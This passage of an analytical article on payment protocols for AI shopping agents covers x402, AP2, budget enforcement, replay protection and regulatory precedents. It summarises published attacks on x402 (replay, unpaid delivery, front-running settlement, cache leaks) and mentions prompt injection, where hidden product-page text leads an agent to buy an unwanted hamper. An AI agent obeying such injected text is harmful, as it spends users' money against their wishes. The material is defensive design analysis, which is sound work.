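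SET was better cryptographically than the card forms that replaced it. Shops put these forms on web pages and encrypted the connection with SSL, which browsers already supported. SSL stopped eavesdroppers from reading the card number in transit, but it didn't show that the customer owned the card, and the merchant still had the number.

SET failed mainly because it required a lot of work from people who had little to gain. Customers had to install wallet software and obtain a digital certificate. Merchants and banks had to buy and connect new systems built to a specification of nearly a thousand pages. Federal law already capped American cardholders' liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50. Merchants often paid for fraud in online sales, so they had a reason to want less of it. But a shop that insisted on SET would have turned away nearly all its customers, while an SSL form worked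 with every browser from the first day.

Some of these obstacles have gone. A modern phone can store a signing key and unlock it with a fingerprint, so the customer has almost nothing to install. Less has changed for merchants. They still have to produce signed checkouts and verify mandates, and they gain little from this until many agents send mandates. Price also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI retired Instant Checkout, its first shopping feature built on ACP, in March 2026. The process was prone to errors, and OpenAI's fee had kept many merchants away.

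Agents that fill in ordinary web forms are today's equivalent of SSL. Most of the agent orders that Forter recorded in late November were placed this way. ChatGPT Wallet also works with a shop's existing checkout, by giving the shop a card number it can accept. AP2 could easily repeat SET's history if merchants see it only as extra work. Its best chance is probably to let payment processors do the checking for small shops, which the specification allows.

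### Linking approval to the amount and the payee

European regulators instead made the link between approval and payment a legal duty. Since September 2019, payment companies in the European Union have had to apply strong customer authentication to most electronic payments that the payer initiates, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments they must also apply dynamic linking, which requires them to show the payer the amount and the payee and to generate an authentication code specific to both. Any change to either makes the code invalid, so a code for paying the grocer $70 can't be used to pay the grocer $75 or to pay someone else $70.

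The law doesn't require the code to cover the goods. Dynamic linking, much like an ACP token, would therefore catch the altered total but not the swapped coffee. But regulators could impose the rule on every bank at once without asking shops to describe their baskets in a common format.

The official fraud figures are encouraging, but they can't separate the effect of dynamic linking from that of the two-factor check, because strong authentication includes both. In their *2024 Report on Payment Fraud*, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank put fraud at €4.3 billion in 2022 and €2.0 billion in the first half of 2023. Payments with strong authentication had lower fraud rates than those without it, particularly for cards. Card fraud rates were about ten times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where strong authentication may not be required.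 Part of that gap must have other causes, because cross-border payments attract more fraud anyway and banks choose which low-risk payments to exempt.

The rule also does not stop a fraudster who persuades the payer to approve the wrong payment, because the screen shows the true amount and payee, and the payer confirms them. European fraud statistics count this separately as manipulation of the payer.

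An open mandate fits these rules badly because there is no exact amount to link to when the user signs it. Exemptions could cover some of these payments. A bank may skip strong authentication for payees on a trusted list that the customer has set up with it, which is close to our user's list of approved shops. It may also do so for a series of equal payments to the same payee, but grocery bills vary from week to week. Remote payments of up to €30 can be exempt too, within a limit on either how many the customer makes in a row or their total. Verifiable Intent's draft expressly makes no claim to comply with the European rules.

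### Asking every time or asking once

Approving every order gives the user a chance to catch mistakes that no verifier can detect, such as whole beans in place of ground coffee. But the user has to look at each order, and research on other kinds of prompts suggests that people often don't.

Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied the screen that once listed an app's permissions before installation. They surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, only 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

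Repeated requests can also wear people down. In 2022, an attacker who had a contractor's password for Uber's systems kept trying to log in, and each attempt sent an approval request to the contractor's phone. The contractor refused at first but eventually accepted one, and the attacker got in.

Other evidence shows that people do respond to some warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through about 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty SSL connections but only about a third of Firefox's. They ignored about a quarter of Chrome's malware and phishing warnings and a tenth of Firefox's. The design of the screen and the kind of threat probably both matter. None of these studies looked at shopping, where a price on the screen may hold people's attention better than a list of permissions.

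The number of approval requests also matters. A household that spends $300 a month in $74 baskets places four orders. Approving each one is unlikely to exhaust anyone, and it gives the user a chance to spot an unwanted hamper. For groceries, approving every order looks like the better default, at least while agents still make mistakes that a user would catch at a glance. This default also has little downside under AP2 because, according to the specification, an ordinary checkout can often replace the mandates when the user approves the exact order.

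Delegation is more useful when a user makes many small purchases or when timing matters. AP2's examples are shoes that the agent should buy once the price drops below $100, and concert tickets that may sell out before the user checks their phone. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by spending limit, category or time period, with biometric checks and records of what they authorised (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). PayBox, a wallet from the payments company MoonPay, already lets users restrict it to purchases under $100, for example, or have it notify them before it buys anything (Fortune, 2026).

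A sensible middle course is to let the agent handle routine orders and ask only about unusual ones. AP2 partly supports this. A verifier that can't evaluate one of the user's limits must return an error, and the agent can then ask the user to approve the exact order. The platform could also ask when a basket contains something the household has never bought. That rule would catch the first hamper, but it would need constant adjustment as people's habits changed, so it fits much better in the platform than in the specification.

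### What a common format can settle

With a common format, a grocer can check the limits a user signed even if one company made the user's phone, another made the agent, and the grocer has no contract with either. AP2 requires verifiers to reject a mandate that contains a limit they don't recognise, so a shop can't ignore a condition it doesn't support. Anyone who defines a new limit must give it a unique name, list its fields and explain how to evaluate it. A grocery category and the ban on non-refundable purchases could both be added to AP2 this way. However, a shop will reject mandates containing a new limit until it updates its software to recognise that limit.

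Developers could also interpret the same payment limit in version 0.2 differently. *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum for one payment as a whole number of cents, so $80 should be 8000. One of its longer examples follows that rule, setting a maximum of 20000 for a $199 pair of shoes. But the short example beside the definition uses 100.50, which only makes sense in dollars. A developer who copied the short example and then received a correct mandate for 8000 might allow an order of $8,000. A few shared test cases would expose this mistake before anyone lost money.

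Even a perfect format proves only that someone used a particular key to approve particular terms. It can't prove that the user read the screen or understood everything that "approved shops" covered. It also can't rule out that a thief signed with the user's phone, or that the user has changed their mind since signing. Network rules that treat a mandate as evidence in a dispute need to allow for all of these cases.

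The specification should define the hash that links order and payment and the meaning of each limit, and it should require unknown limits to be rejected. Platforms can decide for themselves how often to ask the user for approval. A platform can start by asking about every order and ask less often as its agents improve, provided that the user can always choose to be asked.

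## Making sure one payment buys one thing

A valid signature on a $74 grocery order shows that the agent had permission to place it, but not whether the shop has already filled it. If someone copies the signed payment and sends it again, the signature is still valid. Using a valid authorisation again for a purchase or delivery it was not meant to cover is called replay.

Legitimate software also sends repeat requests. If the connection drops before the shop's reply arrives, the agent can't tell whether the order failed or only the reply did. Trying again is safe only if the shop recognises the repeat. Engineers call a request idempotent if it can be repeated safely. IETF's draft web standard *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025) describes an idempotent operation as one whose result stays the same however many times it is applied.

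The shop also has to know when it can rely on the money. Settlement is final once nobody can undo the payment, which may be some time after the payment first appears to succeed.

### An x402 purchase, step by step

All three problems arise in x402, which sells web content within seconds to buyers who have no account. Suppose the grocery agent wants today's vegetable prices from a data service that charges one cent:

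1. The agent sends an ordinary web request for the prices.
2. The server replies with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", and a quote that gives the amount, currency, blockchain, recipient and expiry time.
3. The agent signs a payment on those terms and repeats the request with the signed payment attached.
4. The server passes the payment to a facilitator, a company that deals with the blockchain for it, and the facilitator checks that the payment is valid.
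5. The facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, which records it in a block.
6. The server sends the prices and a confirmation of settlement.

The web exchange takes milliseconds, while the blockchain takes seconds, and its newest blocks are provisional. The network occasionally replaces them with a different version of recent events, which may not include the payment. Each further block, called a confirmation, makes this less likely. A server that delivers after step 4 may therefore lose the payment, and it can't take back the prices it has sent.

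### How payment and delivery come apart

For *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) sent over 25,000 payment requests through 48 configurations, on local blockchains and on Base Sepolia, a public test network with no real money. They also tested four public x402 services on that network and audited three software kits that developers use to add x402: Coinbase's TypeScript kit, and Python and Rust kits from other developers. Three of their attack classes exploit gaps between payment and delivery, and a fourth steers agents to bad sellers before they pay.

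The first class includes servers that deliver before settlement is final. With honest facilitators, up to 5.18% of deliveries went unpaid when the researchers set the chance that the blockchain would drop a payment at 5%. The experiment therefore shows that a server that doesn't wait takes on nearly all of that risk, but it doesn't measure how large the risk is in practice. The researchers saw no such reversals on the public test network. When the facilitator was dishonest and approved payments it never settled, every delivery went unpaid.

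Waiting for three confirmations took around six seconds and cut the measured risk to about zero. Waiting for twelve took about 25 seconds. Li and colleagues recommend at least three for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for those above $10. A 25-second wait is annoying for someone buying a one-cent price list, but it makes no difference to a grocer who will pack the order that afternoon.

The same class includes the opposite failure, in which the customer pays and gets nothing. Some x402 settlement methods don't check that whoever submits a signed payment is the facilitator the payer approved. If an outsider who has seen the payment submits it first, the blockchain treats the facilitator's later attempt as a duplicate, and the server refuses to deliver. The researchers reproduced this on one of the public services. One of x402's settlement contracts already checks the submitter, but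 another doesn't.

The second class is replay. One public service charged a tenth of a cent per request. The researchers sent it 1,000 simultaneous copies of a single payment, and in the worst round it delivered 248 times and collected the money once. The blockchain accepted the payment only once, but the server had not recorded the payment as used before it delivered. In the researchers' own test system, 50 copies produced 50 deliveries without such a record, and adding one stopped the duplicates.

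The audit suggests this was more than one operator's mistake. The Python kit finished sending the paid content before it tried to collect the money. The Rust kit's fast mode had a similar flaw, but its slower mode settled the payment first and delivered the content once. None of the three kits tied a payment to the item it was meant to buy, so a payment for one page could open another on the same server.

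The third class concerns the systems between the customer and the server. Many sites use caches, which store copies of pages to serve later visitors faster. Caches don't distinguish paid pages from free ones. With caching on and no instructions from the seller, the popular web server nginx gave the paid page to all 1,000 visitors who hadn't paid. When the seller's reply included a standard header that forbids storage, none of them received it. One of the public services had the same fault. An intermediary can also confuse a server by duplicating the payment header, but neither nginx nor Caddy, another common web server, duplicated it in 2,000 ordinary requests.

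### The condition for stopping replay

Li and colleagues prove that a server can rule out replay if it does three things. Before delivering, it must record the payment's identifier together with the item bought, in a single step, so that two copies arriving at once can't both find the record empty. It must keep that record for a time T. It must also reject any payment whose timestamp differs from its own clock by more than W, where W is shorter than T. If the server first accepts a payment at time t, then at any later time t′:

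t < t′ ≤ t + T ⇒ Pr(replay) = 0

Without the record, there are deployments in which n copies of a payment always produce n deliveries.

The guarantee lasts only as long as the server keeps its record of the payment, and W < T doesn't quite ensure that it keeps the record long enough. Suppose W is 60 seconds, T is 90 seconds, and a payment carries a timestamp 60 seconds ahead of the server's clock. The server deletes its record after 90 seconds, but the timestamp still counts as fresh for another 30. If the server relies on this check alone, it will accept a copy of the payment during those 30 seconds. Keeping each record for at least twice W prevents this.

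The record must also refer to the right item. If the payment doesn't name what it is for, a server could record "payment 7, vegetable prices" and then accept payment 7 again for fish prices. So the signed payment has to name the item, and the server has to check that it matches the item requested before looking for duplicates.

### Which fixes everyone must share

Five of the six fixes that Li and colleagues propose concern the payment itself. Some work only if the buyer's software, the server and the facilitator all follow the same rule, but a server can adopt others on its own.

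| Failure | Missing check | What everyone must share | What a server can choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery without payment | Is settlement final? | The difference between "verified" and "settled" | How many confirmations to wait for |
| Payment without delivery | Did the approved facilitator submit it? | A signed facilitator field and a settlement contract that enforces it | Which facilitator to use |
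| Replay | Has this payment already bought this item? | A signed identifier and item, in one format, and the rule for duplicates | Where to store the record, and for how long beyond the minimum |
| Leak through a cache | May a cache store this page? | Nothing new, because the web header already exists | Whether to bypass caches altogether |

Whether a safeguard should be optional also depends on who bears the loss. A server that delivers too early risks its own money, so it can reasonably decide how long to wait. When someone else uses up a customer's payment, the customer loses, so the check on who submits the payment shouldn't be optional.

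In May 2026, x402's documentation listed a payment identifier for safe retries as an optional extension. Signed offers and receipts, which could help in a dispute, were also optional. A change proposed on GitHub, still open that month, would have servers store each identifier with a fingerprint of the request, including the amount, recipient and item. A server could then send the saved reply to a repeat with the same fingerprint, but should return an error if a different request used the same identifier. This is better for honest customers than rejecting every duplicate, because a customer who lost the connection after paying can still get what they bought.

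In version 2 of x402, the buyer's payment message also repeats the accepted terms, but the field for the item is optional in the Rust library that docs.rs' *x402-types 2.0.0* documents. IETF's *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), an individual's draft rather than an agreed standard, points out that the base specification defines three messages but no required sequence of payment states. Two servers could therefore both follow the specification but treat a payment as complete at different points. The identifier and the rule for duplicates belong in the core specification because an agent can't retry safely if it has to guess whether a server supports them.

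### How cards separate approval from collection

Card networks deal with the gap between approval and delivery by splitting the payment into two steps, authorisation and capture. When the grocery order goes through, the issuer authorises $74, which means it checks the account and sets the money aside without moving it. The grocer captures the payment later, usually when it ships the order. If it has run out of the $9 coffee, it can capture only $65. If it never ships, it can cancel the authorisation or let it expire, and the user doesn't need a refund.

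A facilitator's approval in x402 gives the seller less assurance than a card issuer's, because the issuer controls the account and can hold the money. A facilitator holds no funds, according to the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, so its approval means only that the payment looked valid when it checked. Li and colleagues suggest that servers that can't wait for confirmations should reserve the money first and settle afterwards, which would bring x402 closer to the card model. The extra step makes sense for a $74 basket, but for a one-cent lookup it may cost more than the occasional unpaid delivery.

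Authorisation doesn't solve everything on cards either. A chargeback can still reverse the payment weeks after capture, and the issuer can't reliably spot an order that an agent has repeated by mistake. Visa's dispute rules have a category for duplicate processing, so even a mature network has to correct some duplicates afterwards.

### One mandate, one order

AP2 can run on cards, so it needs its own way to catch an agent that orders twice. Version 0.1 of *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* warned that a payment token might exist long before the purchase, which leaves time for misuse. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) found that AP2 at the time didn't require verifiers to refuse a mandate they had already accepted. An agent that kept retrying, or someone who found a mandate in a company's logs, could reuse it until it expired.

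The researchers, who work at eBay, simulated a verifier with two extra checks. One recorded each nonce, a value meant for a single use, and refused to accept it twice. The other compared the mandate with the task, agent, merchant and type of action. With only the nonce check, the verifier still accepted an unused mandate at the wrong shop, and with only the comparison, it accepted the same mandate repeatedly at the right one. Together, the checks stopped every attack in the simulation. The baseline, which used the standard AP2 checks, stopped none, but this was inevitable because it had no check for either problem.

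The checks need little time or memory. They took under four milliseconds per payment at 10,000 payments a second. Lan and colleagues put the memory needed at about 12 megabytes, but their test ran for only ten seconds. Keeping records for the full minute they propose would require about six times as much, which is still very little for a payment company.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) notes that version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay. Each closed mandate now contains a hash of the open mandate behind it, and AP2's samples also name the intended recipient and include a nonce. These details make a stolen copy much less useful, but they don't stop the agent from signing a second, entirely genuine closed mandate for another $74 basket, with a new nonce and order hash.

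For this case, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies on a rule that the agent must not present another open mandate until it receives a rejection of the previous one. An agent that obeyed this rule would keep waiting through a delayed confirmation and never buy the five $74 baskets. However, the same specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2's security guidance even assigns the duty to the agent's "non-deterministic portion", in practice the language model, which is the part prompt injection can reach. Credential providers, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

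AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests that the ordinary code guarding the agent's key could block overlapping mandates too. AP2 also requires receipts to be protected so that the model can't forge a rejection. A manipulated model would then have trouble getting a second signature. But the agent's own company runs that code, so shops and banks have to trust that it works.

The rule is also too strict for an honest agent. If the first grocery order succeeds, the agent gets an acceptance, not a rejection, so a literal reading would forbid next week's order even when the user has allowed repeat purchases. If the shop's system crashes and sends no receipt, the agent has to wait until the mandate expires. Aviv and colleagues' own list of security requirements has a better rule, under which verifiers accept each closed mandate once, and an open mandate can support several orders only if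 the user allowed repeats and any overall limits still hold.

The credential provider is the best party to enforce this. Two shops that each receive a $74 order can't see each other's orders, but the provider receives both requests for a payment token and can refuse the second. AP2 should therefore require providers to reject overlapping orders and to return the original result when an agent retries the same order. This leaves one gap when an open mandate lists payment methods held by different providers, because neither would see the other's requests. The simplest remedy is for the user to sign a separate open mandate for each provider, with its own limits.

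## Spending limits across many purchases

Checks on single orders can't stop an agent from buying five $74 baskets on a $300 budget. A verifier can enforce a cap on one order by comparing the price with the signed limit. To enforce a monthly budget, it also needs the amount the agent has already spent. The user signs the mandate before the agent buys anything, so the mandate can't include that amount, and someone has to keep a running total.

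Programmers call a check stateless if it needs only the request, and stateful if it also needs a record of what happened before. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) illustrates the difference with a cap on each transfer and a budget for a whole team. The budget check adds the risk that another payment can change the total after the check but before the money moves, which the paper calls stale authorisation.

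### How agents have overspent

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases of AI agents running over budget, reported by users of 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The bills were for using AI models, not for shopping. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because the feature that shortens long conversations ran in a loop.

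Khan's full catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and gaps that developers acknowledged. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries, and another 11 involve several agents drawing on one budget. The grouping is rough, because two people who sorted the entries agreed only moderately. Khan also chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is. Nobody in these cases stopped an overrun before at least one user had paid for it.

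Some developers try to control an agent's cost by limiting the number of steps it may take. Khan gave several popular tools a task that kept retrying and a spending cap of about half a cent. Tools that counted steps spent up to 1,395% of the cap. Tools that tracked money did better, but they checked the total only after each call, so they allowed one call too many. Limiting a shopping agent to five orders a month has the same weakness as counting steps, because it doesn't limit the price of each order. Five $80 orders would cost $400.

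### Three orders and one old total

An agent can overspend without a loop if it places several orders at once. Suppose it has spent $230 of its $300 monthly limit and sends a $60 order to each of three approved shops at the same moment. Each check correctly adds $60 to the recorded total of $230 and approves the order because $290 is under the limit. Together, the three orders bring the month's spending to $410.

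In general, the total can reach:

s + m × min(c, B − s)

Here s is the recorded spending when the checks run, m is the number of orders checked against that same record, c is the most that any one order can cost, and B is the budget. The largest order that can still pass is the smaller of c and B − s. With $60 orders, the total can reach 230 + 3 × 60 = $410. If each order could cost up to the user's $80 limit, the largest that could pass would be $70, and the total could reach $440.

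The overspend is largest when the remaining budget has room for exactly one more order of the maximum size (s = B − c). The total can then reach B + (m − 1) × c. For the grocery user, this happens at $220, when three simultaneous orders could bring the total to $460 and ten could bring it to $1,020. The $80 cap limits the size of each extra order but not the number of orders. Updating the record faster makes the race less likely but doesn't prevent it.

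### Reserving the money first

To prevent the race, whoever keeps the count must set the money aside at the moment of the check. It approves an order only if:

spent + held + new order ≤ budget

The first $60 order brings the sum to $290, so the keeper approves it and holds $60. The second and third would each bring the sum to $350, so the keeper refuses both. The keeper moves the held $60 to "spent" if the first payment goes through, and releases it if the shop cancels. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proves that reservations keep shared spending within its limit, as long as the check and the hold are a single indivisible step.

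Khan tested this with three simultaneous calls to an AI model. Each call cost 23 units, for a total of 69 against a budget of 60. Without a lock on the shared count, the agents overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock and reservations, they never did. The runs were nearly identical, so they are closer to one clear demonstration than to 30 separate pieces of evidence.

The safer version also allowed only one of the three calls, although the budget could have covered two. Nobody knew the exact price of a call in advance, so the software held 31 units for each one. Groceries are easier, because the shop signs the price before the agent pays. The hold needs to exceed the signed price only if the bill may change, for example because the shop weighs the vegetables later or substitutes a more expensive brand of coffee.

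Holds become harder to manage when a reply goes missing. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that requests a $200 hotel payment and hears nothing back. The payment may still be pending at the provider or may have gone through. If the keeper released the $200 after a timeout, the agent could spend it elsewhere and the hotel payment could still go through. The paper's payment service therefore treats a payment as unresolved until the provider confirms that it went through or never can. In tests of eight cases with a simulated provider, a client that sent 20 requests, including retries, caused the same four payments as a client that sent only eight.

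*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a system for running AI agents that follows a similar rule. The system releases the hold if an operation definitely never started, and charges the maximum if the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists. This is cautious, but a lost message could make $74 of a household's budget unavailable until someone works out what happened.

The keeper should also record the hold before it creates any means of paying. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), the software adds an entry to its ledger before it requests a payment card with a spending limit from a provider. If the system crashes between the two steps, the ledger contains a hold for a card that doesn't exist, which is merely inconvenient. In the opposite order, a crash could leave the agent with a working card that isn't recorded in the ledger.

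### Several verifiers, each with the whole budget

Reservations work only if every payment counts toward the same running total. Two credential providers that can't see each other's requests would each allow the full $300, so the agent could spend $600 without either provider making a mistake. If k verifiers each check a separate part of the spending against the whole budget B, the total can reach k × B. Wei and Xiong point out that the same problem occurs among agents, since two agents that are each allowed one purchase will make two in total.

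Any number of verifiers can enforce the same spending limit if each one sees every payment. A credential provider and a card network, for example, can both check the same card payments against a $300 limit, and the overall limit is still $300. But a payment that bypasses both won't appear in either one's records. Nandi and colleagues show that a payment service cannot detect such a payment from its own records, so it has to control every way the agent can pay.

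Signing a separate mandate for each provider, say $200 by card and $100 by bank transfer, keeps the total within $300. However, the agent might reach the last week of the month with $40 left on each mandate and be unable to buy the usual $74 basket.

Agents can split a budget among themselves in the same way. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for AI agents, subtracts a helper agent's allowance from that of the agent that hired it, so they can't both spend the same money. An early version accepted negative allowances, so an agent that gave a helper minus $50 would have gained $50. The next version fixed this, and a payment specification can avoid the same bug by requiring every amount to be positive.

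### What AP2's budget field does

AP2 defines two limits for repeated purchases. The budget limit caps the total spent under a mandate. The recurrence limit sets how often the agent may reuse the mandate, from on demand to once a year, and optionally how many times. To check the budget, a verifier adds the new payment to all earlier payments under the same mandate and rejects the new payment if the sum exceeds the budget. After approving a payment, the verifier must add the amount to its running total.

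A user can't set a cap of $300 a month directly with either limit. The budget has no period, so it covers the whole life of the mandate, and a monthly recurrence would allow only one order a month. The closest equivalent is a mandate that expires at the end of the month, with a $300 budget and a weekly recurrence. The user would have to sign a new one every month, but the weekly spacing would make the verifier refuse the second $74 basket from the agent that misreads a delayed confirmation.

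The order of AP2's steps is a more serious weakness. A verifier that checks the total, approves the payment and only then updates its record could approve all three $60 orders before it counts any of them. A careful developer would prevent this, but the specification should require verifiers to reserve the amount when they check it. It should also define when a cancelled order or a refund restores the budget. Otherwise, two verifiers will calculate different totals from the same payments.

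It is also unclear who keeps the official total. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the credential provider and, where it takes part, the card network to check every payment limit, but it defines no message for sharing a total between them. Its example budget, 1000.00, also repeats the confusion between dollars and cents in AP2's limit on single payments.

Some AP2 software doesn't enforce these limits yet. According to FARIGATE's *What your agent platform must present*, the company's verifier records budget and recurrence limits as evidence, but enforcing them is still on its roadmap. Unless another verifier enforces the limits, a household's agent could overspend, and FARIGATE's verifier would record it without preventing it.

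### Where to keep the count

Each possible keeper sees different purchases.

| Keeper | What it can count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Everything it buys, by any payment method | Prompt injection can corrupt the count, and copies of the agent may not share it |
| Wallet or platform | Everything bought through that company | It misses purchases made elsewhere |
| Issuer | Every charge to one account | It may not know which charges came from the agent |
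| Prepaid balance | Everything paid from the balance | The user has to tie up money in advance |
| Smart contract | Every payment that goes through it | It works only where the shop takes digital currency |
| Shared service | Every purchase that participants report | Many companies have to join, and one operator holds all the records |

The agent should still keep its own count so that it doesn't plan baskets the household can't afford. Khan found that a four-line counter kept a single agent within the cap as well as a much more elaborate program did. But neither program would protect the household from an attacker who controlled the agent.

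A platform can do more because it can track spending in ordinary code that the model can't alter. The payments company Dakota shows developers how much remains of a standing limit after subtracting past spending and scheduled payments. If that amount didn't account for scheduled payments, an agent could commit too much money and discover this only when a payment to a supplier failed on its due date.

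For an ordinary household, the card issuer looks like the best party to keep the spending limit. It already reserves money when it authorises a card payment, and its limit applies even when an agent fills in a shop's normal web form and no mandate exists. The issuer can separate the agent's purchases from the user's by giving the agent its own card number with a $300 monthly limit. Several card companies already sell numbers like this, mainly to businesses. The limit won't cover purchases from a different bank account, but the user can choose not to give the agent access to one.

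A prepaid balance is even simpler. The user loads $300 on the first of the month, and the agent can't spend more than that. Khan's example is ATXP, a payment provider that refuses an agent's requests once the agent's wallet is empty. An automatic top-up would remove the limit. Prepayment also ties up extra money when prices are uncertain. Khan estimates that a business running 1,000 AI sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would have to set aside $3,000 to cover $500 of actual use.

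A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain and can control money there. It processes payments one at a time, so two orders can't both rely on the same outdated total. Coinbase's Spend Permissions, for example, let a user set a spending limit per period, which expresses "$300 a month" better than AP2's budget field does. On a public blockchain, though, anyone can see the amount and time of each payment.

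### EMVCo's shared record

The card industry has also proposed a shared count. On September 1, 2026, EMVCo (2026), the technical body behind chip cards, published a draft framework for card payments by agents and invited comments until September 30. The draft introduces "Intent Services", where companies involved in a payment could register what a consumer has authorised, look it up and update it before, during and after a purchase. EMVCo gives cumulative budgets as one of the main reasons for these services.

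PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three purchases stay within the limit, but the fourth exceeds it, even though the card is valid and the merchant has done nothing wrong. Clinton Allen, who chairs EMVCo's task force on agent payments, presents the service as an addition to signed records such as Verifiable Intent. The signature would prove what the user originally allowed, and the service would record what had happened since.

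A shared record would solve the problem of separate counts, but it might not prevent the race. EMVCo's announcement mentions registering, retrieving and managing intent, but not reserving part of a budget. If three issuers retrieve the same $230 at the same time, they can still approve $180 of orders between them. The final specification should let an issuer reserve $60 in one request and confirm or release it in another.

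EMVCo hasn't settled such details yet. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) still described the framework as under development on October 2, two days after comments closed. Adoption is also voluntary. In Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), the payments consultant Eric Grover welcomes the effort but calls agreement among competing networks "notoriously slow and highly political".

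A shared record reduces privacy, because its operator could see where and when a household shops across all its cards. But keeping the count requires only the amounts, the times and a random identifier for the budget. The service could also answer "yes" or "no" instead of giving the remaining balance, so that shops can't set their prices to match it.

The operator could also become a single point of failure. If the service goes down and issuers refuse every payment, households can't buy food through their agents, but if issuers approve everything, nothing enforces the budget until the service comes back. In a similar situation, a card network can decide for an issuer whose systems are down, within limits the issuer set earlier. An intent service could set aside part of the budget for each issuer, perhaps $80, to use during an outage. If the service subtracts these amounts from the main budget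 first, total spending can't exceed $300, though some of the money may be stuck with an issuer that doesn't need it.

### India's rules for recurring payments

India's central bank relies partly on customers to notice overspending. Under rules it introduced in 2019 and fully enforced from October 2021, a customer who sets up recurring card payments must pass an extra identity check, such as a one-time code. The issuer must then notify the customer of the merchant, amount and date at least 24 hours before each charge. The customer can cancel that payment or the whole arrangement. Each charge above a threshold requires another identity check.

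These rules would give the grocery user a good chance to stop the runaway agent. The user would receive five notices of $74 payments a day before any money moved, and could cancel four of the payments. But the user would have to spot the pattern, because the threshold applies to each payment, not the month's total. Someone who received notices every day might well stop reading them.

A day's notice also doesn't suit every purchase. In 2024, the central bank exempted automatic top-ups of road-toll and transit balances, which happen whenever the balance runs low. An agent buying concert tickets would need a similar exemption, but one that orders groceries every Thursday would not. Another option for purchases at short notice is UPI, the Indian bank transfer system, which lets a customer reserve a sum in their own bank account for one merchant to draw on in several payments.

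The threshold for an extra check began at 2,000 rupees, rose to 5,000 in 2021 and reached 15,000 (about $190 at the time) in 2022. Insurance premiums, mutual fund payments and credit card bills later got a limit of 100,000. A protocol with the first figure in its specification would have needed several new versions within a few years. It makes more sense for the specification to define how to send a notice or request another check, and for regulators, networks or users to choose the amounts.

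The Indian rules also show that a mandatory safeguard can block payments customers want, as well as unwanted charges, if it takes effect before companies are ready. Many subscription payments failed in October 2021 because banks and merchants hadn't finished connecting their systems.

### Knight Capital and limits outside the algorithm

Stockbrokers had to deal with fast automated buyers long before shops did. Some brokers used to let customers' trading programs send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, with no checks. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 to stop this. A broker with direct access to an exchange must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset financial limit. It must also have safeguards against duplicate orders and orders with mistaken prices or sizes.

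Two details of the rule are especially useful for agent payments. The broker, not the customer whose program is trading, must have direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. Brokers should also count orders when they enter them, as with a reservation, and not only when trades go through. The SEC explained this when it adopted the rule, noting that automated programs can build up large commitments very quickly.

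Knight Capital, a large American broker, applied the rule badly in 2012. According to the SEC's settlement order of October 2013, Knight installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. On August 1, orders reaching the eighth server triggered old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The code split large orders into small ones, and it had once used a running count of completed trades to determine when to stop. Knight had moved that count to another part of the software in 2005 and never retested the old code.

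The server therefore kept sending orders that it had already filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but no automatic check applied that limit to new orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, and staff had to notice any problem themselves. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

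The rule had been in force for about a year by then, so a legal duty to have limits didn't guarantee that they worked. Knight was also trading through its own software, so one company controlled both the algorithm and the safeguards. AP2 allows the same arrangement when one firm runs the agent, the wallet and the approval screen. Network rules could require such a firm to keep its budget count in a separate system that every payment must pass through. They could also require regular tests that the system refuses payments when the agent tries to exceed the limit.

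## Identifying the agent and who stands behind it

A card issuer can count what an agent spends, but the grocer still has to decide whether to serve it. A request for rice and coffee at two in the morning might come from a household's agent, a rival shop copying prices or a thief testing stolen cards. The industry calls this the identity problem, but the word covers four separate questions:

- Which software is calling?
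- Which company operates it?
- Which user does it act for?
- Does it behave well?

Answering one question helps the grocer little with the others. A thief can use a reputable company's agent with someone else's account. The agent that buys a $60 gift hamper after reading hidden text on a product page may be well-known software from a known company, shopping for a real customer.

### A signed web request, step by step

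Browsers and bots have long identified themselves to websites with a line of text called the user agent string, which anyone can copy. Websites also look at a visitor's IP address, but many agents run on rented cloud computers, so the address may reveal more about the cloud company than about the agent's operator.

Web Bot Auth uses a signature instead. It applies HTTP Message Signatures, a general web standard for signing chosen parts of a request. The draft by Meunier and Major (2026), *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, works like this:

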